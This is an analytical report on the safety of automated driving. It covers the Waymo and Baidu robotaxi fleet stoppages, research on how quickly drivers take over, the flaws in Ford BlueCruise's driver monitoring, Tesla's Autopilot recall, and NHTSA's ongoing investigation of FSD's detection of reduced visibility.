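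GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises Fast Company magazine's review of city documents. On the day the traffic lights went out, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more almost 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent nearly three hours on those calls. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in the article that a robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

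Waymo was slow to withdraw the cars. It was still offering rides at 4 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m.

A backlog can form quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and 20 staff members each spend 30 seconds per request. Together they can handle 2,400 requests an hour, more than twice the normal load. If a power cut triples the requests to 3,000 an hour, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and after an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. Forty staff members could keep up, but on a normal day they would be idle about four-fifths of the time.

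Stopped cars also block one another. Stanford CIS notes that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate problem. A fleet in gridlock therefore needs someone who can see where all the cars are and choose the order in which they move.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, and it addresses the cause of the backlog better than extra staff would. But Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how often staff had stopped a car from making a mistake, which Waymo did not include in its account.

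Cummings wants federal regulation and backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). In the same article, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake is a harder test than a power cut because it could disable the phone network and block the roads at the same time.

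### Baidu's mass stop in Wuhan

At about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of stationary Baidu robotaxis. More than 100 had stopped because of a "system malfunction", according to a preliminary police investigation reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their cars were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

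Police reported no injuries, but *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes several rear-end collisions involving drivers who could not avoid the stationary cars. It also says that the emergency buttons and in-car phones did not bring effective help. At least one passenger did reach an agent, however.

凤凰网 attributes the stop to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. Baidu has not confirmed this. If this explanation is correct, the cars' own sensors were probably still working, and many of the cars could have pulled over. Stopping on the spot may be tolerable when one car loses its connection on a slow street, but here the rule stopped a whole fleet at once, including cars on fast roads. The lost connection would also have cut off remote assistance when every car needed it.

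A Chinese national standard addresses this weakness. Its drafters completed the version for approval on 16 June. According to 凤凰网, the standard requires the car's own system to carry out a reasonable control strategy when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The rule's value depends on whether inspectors accept a stop in the middle lane of a ring road as reasonable.

Baidu's cars returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly in outlying districts with simpler roads, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). As of early September, the company had not published the cause of the failure or what it had changed. A direct test would be to cut the connection to several cars at once on a closed multi-lane road and count how many reach the shoulder without help.

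## Warning the driver and handing over control

When perception fails in a level 2 or 3 car, the driver is often the remaining protection. The car can sound an alert and hand over control, but this helps only if the driver responds in time and can see the road better than the sensors. The driver's view is probably still clear if mud covers a camera, but in dense fog it may be no better than the camera's.

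Every step of a handover is harder for a level 3 driver, who may be watching a film, than for a level 2 driver, who should already be watching the road.

### From the alert to a steady car

| Step | Level 2 driver | Level 3 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | Should rarely need it | Has to break off from another activity |
| Look up | Should already be looking at the road | Looks from a screen to the road |
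| Understand the scene | Should already know where other vehicles are | Has to work out the lanes, the traffic and the reason for the request |
| Act | Moves hands to the wheel if driving hands-free | May have to put something down first |
| Steady the car | Corrects speed and steering | Does the same with less idea of what is coming |

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. Most used driving simulators, and only five used a real car. Participants had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Takeover time ran from the takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard if there was no request, to the first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

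Much of that range reflects how urgent the situation was. In a 2016 experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In a 2018 experiment with a 60-second countdown, participants took 19.8 seconds to respond. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time, so a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to respond faster.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which gives better evidence of cause and effect.

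| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s* |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s* |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Takeover request given, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
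| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s* |

*Five or fewer experiments.

Because drivers get faster with practice, experiments with repeated takeovers probably make them look faster than they would be on the road, where a driver may go months without a takeover request. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individuals could take much longer than the average and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions that slowed the average driver also increased the differences between drivers, so a car needs extra margin when its driver is likely to be slow.

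These takeover times end when the driver first acts, before the car is steady. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds and swerves therefore has a short takeover time despite taking over badly. Zhang and colleagues did not measure takeover quality, but they cite a review of eleven studies which found that drivers given more time responded later and took over better. It judged less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, suggested that 10 seconds was adequate.

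### Warnings that drivers notice

A warning light works only if the driver is looking towards it. In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a Michigan highway. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, 80% missed the first flashing green light, which was the signal to take the wheel, though they noticed later warnings. General Motors says the study does not reflect its current system. In Ford's 2019 test of its own prototype on a California highway, 10% of drivers did not respond to the first prompts when Ford simulated an event that required them to take over.

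Sound and vibration reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, which fits the 1.41-second advantage in the table. A car at 108 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. A newer review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that takeover alerts shortened takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, by 14.8%. The earlier review found a far smaller effect for alerts, 0.58 seconds, or about a fifth of its average takeover time. Both reviews support using alerts, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

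Loud alarms for every brief lapse would annoy drivers, so manufacturers usually stage their alerts. The NTSB describes the sequence that a 2022 Ford with BlueCruise used when its cabin camera detected that the driver was looking away from the road:

| Driver's behaviour | Car's response |
|---|---|
| Looks away for 5 seconds | Shows a message and sounds a chime, or shows only the message if the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
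| Keeps looking at the panel for 3 more seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still does not look up | Adds continuous sound and vibration |
| Still does not respond | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in the San Antonio crash, the car travels 167 metres before the first alert and, if that alert is silent, another 100 metres before the chime.

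### Ten seconds at motorway speed

UN Regulation 157 gives the driver of a level 3 car 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre, except in emergencies such as a severe failure. At 108 km/h, the car travels 300 metres in that time. In fog that limits visibility to 50 metres, this is six times as far as the driver or the camera can see.

Driving at the speed limit set by sight does not close the gap. The table uses the dry-road speeds calculated earlier.

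| Detection range | Highest safe speed | Distance in 2.72 s (average takeover) | Distance in 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 79 m | 292 m |
| 60 m | 80 km/h | 60 m | 222 m |
| 30 m | 54 km/h | 41 m | 150 m |
| 15 m | 36 km/h | 27 m | 100 m |

In every row, the car travels about three to seven times its detection range in the 10 seconds. It will therefore meet objects that it could not detect when it sent the request, and must handle them itself. A level 3 car has to either send the request before conditions become too bad for it, or have a reduced mode that is safe in those conditions for at least 10 seconds.

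How early the system can send a takeover request depends on what is impairing its perception. The car can predict some glare minutes ahead from the sun's position and the direction of the road, though clouds, tall buildings and reflections from a wet surface make the prediction less exact. A camera may detect a fog bank several hundred metres away on a straight road by day, but not behind a bend or on an unlit road at night. Mud can cover a lens with no notice.

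Slowing down during the request helps in all these cases. If the car brakes gently from 108 to 54 km/h, at 2 metres per second squared, it covers 206 metres in the 10 seconds instead of 300, and the driver takes over at half the speed. A driver who takes over at 108 km/h in 50-metre visibility sees a stopped car only 1.7 seconds before reaching it, too late for even an expert to stop.

Zhang and colleagues analysed 18 variables and found that drivers took over about half a second sooner when they could anticipate the request, for example from the traffic or weather. A level 2 driver who watches fog approach has this advantage over a level 3 driver absorbed in a film. Visibility was not one of the 18 variables, so the takeover experiments do not show how much fog or glare slows a driver's understanding of the scene.

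### When no alert comes

The most dangerous perception failures produce no alert, because software cannot warn about a stopped car it has missed. Takeover experiments probably understate the danger of these silent failures. Drivers took only 0.58 seconds longer on average to take over without a request, but they knew they were being studied, and the average leaves out any driver who never reacted.

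Crash records show what happens when nobody reacts. In NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the agency describes its review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

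| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to respond, almost twice the average takeover time in the experiments. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes for which NHTSA had data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures leave out the errors that drivers caught, as do the NTSB's crash investigations, but they show that many of the crashes were avoidable and that poor visibility was often not the problem.

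Drivers can also cause a silent handover. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver had apparently cancelled Autopilot's steering by accident, usually by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. Of the 55 cases that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 ended in a crash within 5 seconds. A distinct sound when steering ends would help, but resuming steering automatically after a small correction would remove most of the problem. Other manufacturers' systems did this in NHTSA's tests.

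### What Ford's driver monitoring missed

ISO counts driver inattention at level 2 as foreseeable misuse. Many cars check for it by measuring the small forces that a driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. This shows that someone is touching the wheel, but not where they are looking. A cabin camera can check attention more directly by tracking the driver's eyes and head, but its value depends on how attention is defined in the software.

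In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the Ford's driver looked at the central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds, and glanced at the road after each one, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring software rated the driver attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because a 0.2-second glance was enough to reset its 5-second timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, looking away 96% of the time.

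The driver had received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At 74.7 mph, the car was about 270 metres from the stationary Honda when the later alert came. The alert did not prevent the crash, which shows that alerts achieve little if the driver looks up briefly and then returns to the screen.

The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness. The software recorded the driver as looking towards the windscreen for the last 5 seconds, but a cabin image showed a rectangular object, probably a phone, in the driver's hand near the top of the steering wheel. When NTSB investigators had a test driver look directly at a phone held in the same position in the same model of car, the monitor consistently classified the driver as looking at the road.

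Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, sets stricter limits for its top ratings:

| Behaviour | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added up | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road needed to reset the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
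| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds, which would have triggered an alert under the Euro NCAP rule. The driver may not have heeded it, given their response to the earlier alerts.

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. The United States still has no performance standard for such monitoring, whereas the EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

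IIHS began rating the safeguards of level 2 systems in 2024. Its tests check whether the car detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, or a weight hung on the steering wheel to imitate a hand. The magazine *Consumer Reports* also rates level 2 systems, and according to the NTSB, the two rated some of the same vehicles differently. These ratings can identify safeguards that are easy to fool, but a good score does not show that drivers will stay attentive over months of ordinary use.

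### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with a system that would operate in many conditions. Drivers had crashed even while satisfying Tesla's checks. Autopilot also resisted manual steering and switched its steering off when the driver overcame the resistance, which could discourage people from taking part in the driving.

In December 2023, Tesla used a software update to recall 2,031,220 cars, the number given in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). According to Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed, recall query opened*, the update included measures for driving outside controlled-access highways and near traffic controls, and a lockout that suspends the steering feature if a driver is repeatedly inattentive. The lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to alerts, because they can lose the feature if they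 don't. But it takes effect only after repeated lapses, and any one of those can end in a crash.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure whether drivers became more attentive. In April 2024, the agency had already begun investigating whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse. The opt-in is a weakness because inattentive drivers are the least likely to choose stricter supervision.

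We cannot tell from twenty crashes among two million cars whether the remedy worked unless we also know how far the cars were driven before and after it. NHTSA's own tests provide more direct evidence. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that, with the camera obscured, the agency could not identify any difference in when the car began warning an inattentive driver before and after the remedy.

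### Names, manuals and UN Regulation 171

Drivers also form expectations before they switch a system on. NHTSA objected that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas competitors generally use words such as "assist" or "team". The argument is plausible, but the agency's crash analysis does not separate the effect of the name from the effect of weak driver monitoring.

Manuals and training can correct specific misunderstandings. In Ford's 2019 test, 60% of drivers wrongly believed the car would steer itself back if it left its lane. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. But knowing the limits does not keep a driver attentive. The NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either BlueCruise crash or in the level 2 crashes it had investigated earlier.

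UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, combines several of these measures for level 2 systems. The car must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, whether their eyes are on the road, or both. It must warn a disengaged driver and come to a stop if the driver still does not respond. Manufacturers must describe what the system can do, and should not advertise it with terms that national authorities consider misleading. The regulation states that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

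Its newer amendments strengthen the monitoring but also allow the car to do more. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a further series of amendments and submitted it for a vote in June. Under this series, a car could overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky* (2026). A separate proposal from April would allow systems not to ask drivers to hold the wheel at speeds up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

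China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's representative warned that the changes could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records the reply that the amendments added new uses and were not meant to correct safety deficiencies, which doesn't answer China's question. Regulators should have data on how well drivers supervise existing systems before they allow systems that demand less of drivers.

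### Does a supervising driver make the car safer?

The argument for having drivers supervise is that people and software tend to miss different things. Moments before each BlueCruise crash, the driver of the car ahead swerved around the same stationary vehicles, although in Philadelphia that driver then lost control and hit a barrier. Tesla drivers corrected most phantom braking. Ford argues that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and says that drivers have travelled more than half a billion miles with it.

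That condition matters. Let h be the share of hazards that an unassisted driver fails to handle, m the share that the system fails to handle, and s the share of the system's failures that the supervising driver also fails to catch. Supervised driving is safer when:

m × s < h

Suppose an unassisted driver fails once in 1,000 hazards and the system once in 100. The supervised car is then safer as long as the driver catches more than 90% of the system's errors. If the system improves to one failure in 500, the driver needs to catch only more than half. A better system can therefore be safe with less reliable supervision, but it also gives drivers fewer reminders that they are needed. According to Regulation 171, drivers are more likely to trust the system and relax their supervision as it improves.

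Research cited by the NTSB found that drivers use phones and screens more with level 2 systems than when driving manually, and look away from the road for longer. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues found considerably more phone and screen use with later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, than with earlier ones from the same manufacturer. Letting the driver share the steering can counter some of this, but only in hands-on systems. In a 2024 study by Fuchs and colleagues, shared steering kept the car less precisely centred but kept drivers more engaged.

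A 2024 IIHS study, also cited by the NTSB, provides the most direct comparison of crash rates. It compared Nissan and BMW cars that had level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After accounting for factors such as headlights and visibility, IIHS found that the cars with level 2 systems did not have a lower crash rate, and concluded that these systems are mainly convenience features. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer hands-free systems with camera monitoring.

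Manufacturers' figures do not show whether those newer systems improve safety. Ford gives no crash rate for unassisted drivers on the same roads to compare with its half a billion miles, and the NTSB found that Ford learned of one fatal crash from an online forum and of the other from investigators. Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but typically counts only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. According to NHTSA, airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. There is good evidence so far that emergency braking improves safety, but not that adding continuous steering under human supervision does.

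## The US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system, uses its cameras both to perceive the road and to detect when their view of it is degraded. If glare or dust causes both to fail, only the driver can prevent a crash, and may get no warning. NHTSA has been investigating crashes of this kind since October 2024.

### From the loss of radar to the first inquiry

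When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's first phase.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit and killed a pedestrian. Notebookcheck places the crash in Rimrock, Arizona, and *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies the car as a 2021 Model Y. Manufacturers must report certain crashes involving driver assistance to NHTSA, and Tesla reported this one on 27 June 2024, 212 days after the crash. Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection the next day. NHTSA later opened a separate audit of Tesla's crash reports, many of which arrived several months or more after the crashes, according to *Information Request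 ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

NHTSA opened the visibility investigation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, listed in its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). The investigation covers only reduced visibility that the car's own equipment cannot overcome. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) gives ordinary rain and darkness as examples of conditions a car may be able to overcome, with its wipers and headlights. The investigation therefore provides little evidence about how FSD performs on a normal night or a wet day.

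On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged failure | Not reacting appropriately to reduced visibility | Not detecting a degraded state and warning the driver |

The number of cars grew by a third after NHTSA added newer model years, so the increase does not mean that the problem spread. The change in the alleged failure matters more. The first version included the car's response, such as whether it slowed down. Under the second, a car might pass even if it drove into a dust cloud at full speed, as long as it had warned its driver in time.

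### What happened in the nine crashes

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash, when the driver had almost no time to respond.

NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of more crashes in similar surroundings. In each one, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Some coverage applies this finding to all nine crashes, but NHTSA's wording seems to refer only to the ones it found later.

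NHTSA's table lists two injury incidents but only one injured person, perhaps because it counts the fatal crash as one of the two. This may be why Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail, reported two injury crashes in addition to the fatal one.

An attentive driver might have avoided some of these crashes without an alert, but NHTSA has not published how far the drivers could see or whether they were watching the road. In fog, drivers have reason to suspect that the cameras may see poorly, because their own view is poor too. In low sun, a driver with sunglasses and a lowered visor may see the road well and have no reason to suspect that the cameras cannot. An alert is therefore especially important in glare.

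The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The headings of Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) and *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) show that the agency had also asked Tesla for data on 22 reported incidents in December 2025 and on 8 in March 2026. NHTSA has not published how many of them involved poor visibility. Six recent incidents are under review as potentially related.

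### An update that might have affected three of the nine

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its update to the degradation detection "may have affected" three of them if it had been installed. This is weaker than saying that the update would have prevented them, because an earlier alert counts as an effect even if the driver would still have crashed.

The comparison may also overstate the update's benefit. Tesla started work on the update the day after reporting the fatal crash, and NHTSA describes updates made in response to known crashes, so Tesla may have tested the software partly on crashes it had used to develop it. The result is also imprecise because it is based on only nine crashes. Even if they were a random sample of such crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the share affected would run from about 7% to 70%.

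In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the opening summary of the engineering analysis, NHTSA extended its concern to the detection system "both as originally deployed and later updated". Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* takes this to mean that failures also occurred after the update. They may have, but the summary does not identify a crash in a car with the updated software.

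NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, but the analysis can end without a recall. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency typically completes such analyses within 18 months, which would mean finishing this one by September 2027.

### The letter of 2 July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests to Tesla. The table lists some that bear most directly on the detection system.

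| Subject | What NHTSA wants | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Two visibility checks | Correct alarms, false alarms, misses and thresholds | How often each check fails |
| Timing | Seconds from the first view of an obscurity to recognition, alert and switch-off | Whether drivers have time to act |
| Range | Maximum detection distance in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | Whether FSD drives faster than it can see |
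| False alarms | Changes since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless slowing, with any trade-offs | Whether Tesla accepted more misses |
| Mileage | Monthly distance since July 2024 in each driving mode | Crashes per mile with FSD on |

The two checks are the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA does not explain the names, but the first is presumably the older check. The second may be the update that Tesla began in June 2024, since NHTSA asks whether each crashed car had it.

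For both checks, NHTSA asked for the size of the training and test sets and the number of examples that show fog, glare or dust. These numbers matter because a high overall detection rate can hide a complete failure in one condition. If a test set has 950 examples of fog and 50 of dust, a check that detects 900 of the fog examples and none of the dust examples still has an overall detection rate of 90%. NHTSA did not explicitly ask for separate error counts for each condition, so Tesla could answer with totals that hide such a failure.

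The timing request divides the delay into stages. Suppose a car at 60 mph takes 2 seconds to recognise that dust is impairing its cameras and another second to alert the driver, who responds 2.72 seconds later, the average in the takeover experiments. By then the car has travelled 153 metres, and it needs another 60 to stop. Each second Tesla removed from the first two stages would shorten the total by 27 metres. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, for which the delay has no upper limit.

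#### From a red alert to a yellow one

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants Tesla's reasons for the change and any studies of its effect on safety. The fatal crash happened before 2024, so the change cannot have contributed to it.

Tesla may have had a sensible reason to make the alert silent. If it often came on when FSD was driving well, drivers would have learned to ignore a chime. But the takeover experiments showed that drivers respond more slowly to a purely visual alert. A better remedy for frequent false alarms would be to keep the chime for severe degradation and use the silent message for milder cases.

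#### Photon counting

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the light readings from each pixel before the usual processing turns them into a picture. This could recover detail that the processing discards, but not detail lost to saturated pixels or to dense fog and dust.

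NHTSA asks for test results in reduced visibility and for Tesla's view of whether the feature would have helped in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds of its visibility checks because of photon counting. A higher threshold would avoid needless alerts if the cameras do work better in glare, but it would suppress alerts that drivers need if Tesla overestimated the improvement.

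Another request concerns which cars can use the feature. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026), Musk acknowledged in April 2026 that Hardware 3, the computers and cameras Tesla installed from early 2019 to early 2023, cannot support driving without supervision. This does not establish whether these cars can run photon counting, but many of them would be unable to use a software remedy that needs newer hardware.

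#### "Radar Saves Us"

During the first phase, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA now wants the communications, test records and data behind it. The agency calls the document particularly relevant to design changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The contents of Tesla's "Radar Saves Us" document are not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that it almost certainly contains an analysis of situations that radar catches and cameras miss. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests mostly on the document's title. The document could equally describe an old case in which radar helped, or a proposal that Tesla tested and rejected. NHTSA has read the document, so its description is better evidence that the document matters, but that description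 does not reveal what Tesla concluded.

Electrek also published private messages in which Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Test records from around the time Tesla dropped radar in 2021 would be more useful than either the title or the messages. NHTSA asks for those records separately, including any validation in reduced visibility before and after the change.

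#### Claims about driving in all conditions

NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

If Tesla tells NHTSA that these statements are accurate, it places fog and glare within the conditions FSD is meant to handle, which makes the crashes harder to excuse. Calling them inaccurate would mean admitting that it misinformed the people who have to supervise the system. Tesla can reply that "Supervised" is part of the name and that its manuals require drivers to pay attention, but several of the listed posts weaken that defense, including one that shows a driver making espresso at the wheel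 and talking about taking a nap.

NHTSA had raised a related concern in a 2025 e-mail to Tesla. Topka (2025), who heads the agency's defects office, objected to a function that appeared to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. Such drivers are also less likely to notice that fog has set in.

### Tesla's answers and public defence

Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The new deadline of 23 September applied to requests including those about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. The August deadline still applied to those about error counts, timing, mileage, the alert change and public claims. As of early December, there seems to be no public record of an answer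 to any of the 24 requests, a recall or a decision to close the case.

Even if Tesla has answered in full, the public may never learn the detection system's error rates. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their own cars, and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later reply was entirely confidential. Land Line found that nearly all 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained requests for redaction.

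Tesla has a fair case for protecting its algorithms and training data, but a much weaker one for hiding detection and false-alarm rates. Owners could use those rates to judge how far they can rely on the software, and competitors would learn little from them about how it works.

Tesla publicly defends FSD mainly with its overall crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions (those that set off an airbag) with FSD on, compared with about 699,000 for the average US driver. The fairer comparison is with manually driven Teslas with emergency braking and similar features active, which go about 2.1 million miles between such collisions. This reduces FSD's advantage from more than 7 times to between 2.4 and 2.7 times.

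As with Waymo's record, a good average doesn't rule out a weakness in rare conditions. Suppose FSD has one major collision every 5.4 million miles, or 185 in a billion miles. If 0.5% of those miles (5 million) are in conditions that impair the cameras, and 25 of the collisions happen there, FSD would have one major collision every 200,000 miles in those conditions. That is more than ten times the average rate of the manually driven Teslas, although their rate would also be higher than average in glare and fog.

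Senators have also disputed Tesla's overall safety statistics, calling them misleading and incomplete in a letter of 16 June that cited a Reuters investigation (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The questions that Senator Markey's office lists include whether NHTSA has obtained the mileage data and crash definitions behind the statistics.

In September 2026 Tesla released Automatic Collision Evasion, which can steer, brake or accelerate to avoid an imminent frontal collision on a highway. It works only on cars with the newer Hardware 4, according to Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026). The feature could help when FSD detects a vehicle late, but not when the cameras never detect it. Tesla also promises that FSD version 15 will predict hazards earlier. Teslarati's accounts of both changes mention no change to the visibility alerts.

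### Why nine crashes give no rate

The investigation has not established a defect, and the published figures are not enough to work out how often the detection system fails. To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how many miles cars drove in glare, fog and dust with FSD on. The table shows how the rate changes with that mileage, assuming for illustration that drivers covered 2 billion miles in total with FSD on over the period when the crashes occurred. The last column assumes that half the crashes went unreported.

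| Share of miles in poor visibility | Miles in poor visibility | Miles per crash with 9 crashes | Miles per crash with 18 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 million | 222,000 | 111,000 |
| 1% | 20 million | 2.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 3% | 60 million | 6.7 million | 3.3 million |

The highest result is 60 times the lowest. Tesla's answer to NHTSA's mileage request would give the total distance driven with FSD on, but not the share driven in poor visibility.

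Tesla could estimate that share from its driving logs. It could calculate likely glare from the time and the car's position and direction of travel, take fog and dust from weather records, and have people review a sample of the video. It should not use its own visibility checks for the estimate, because that would leave out the stretches where the checks missed poor visibility. The video sample would also show how often the checks missed it, including the many cases in which the road happened to be clear or the driver intervened. NHTSA could then compare FSD's crash rate on stretches with poor visibility with that of manually driven Teslas in the same conditions.

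## How much risk remains when the measures are combined

A crash in low sun usually requires several measures to fail within the same few seconds. Engineers can calculate the residual risk for a condition like this with an event tree, which starts from the condition and multiplies the probabilities of the failures that must follow for a crash to happen.

### An event tree for low sun

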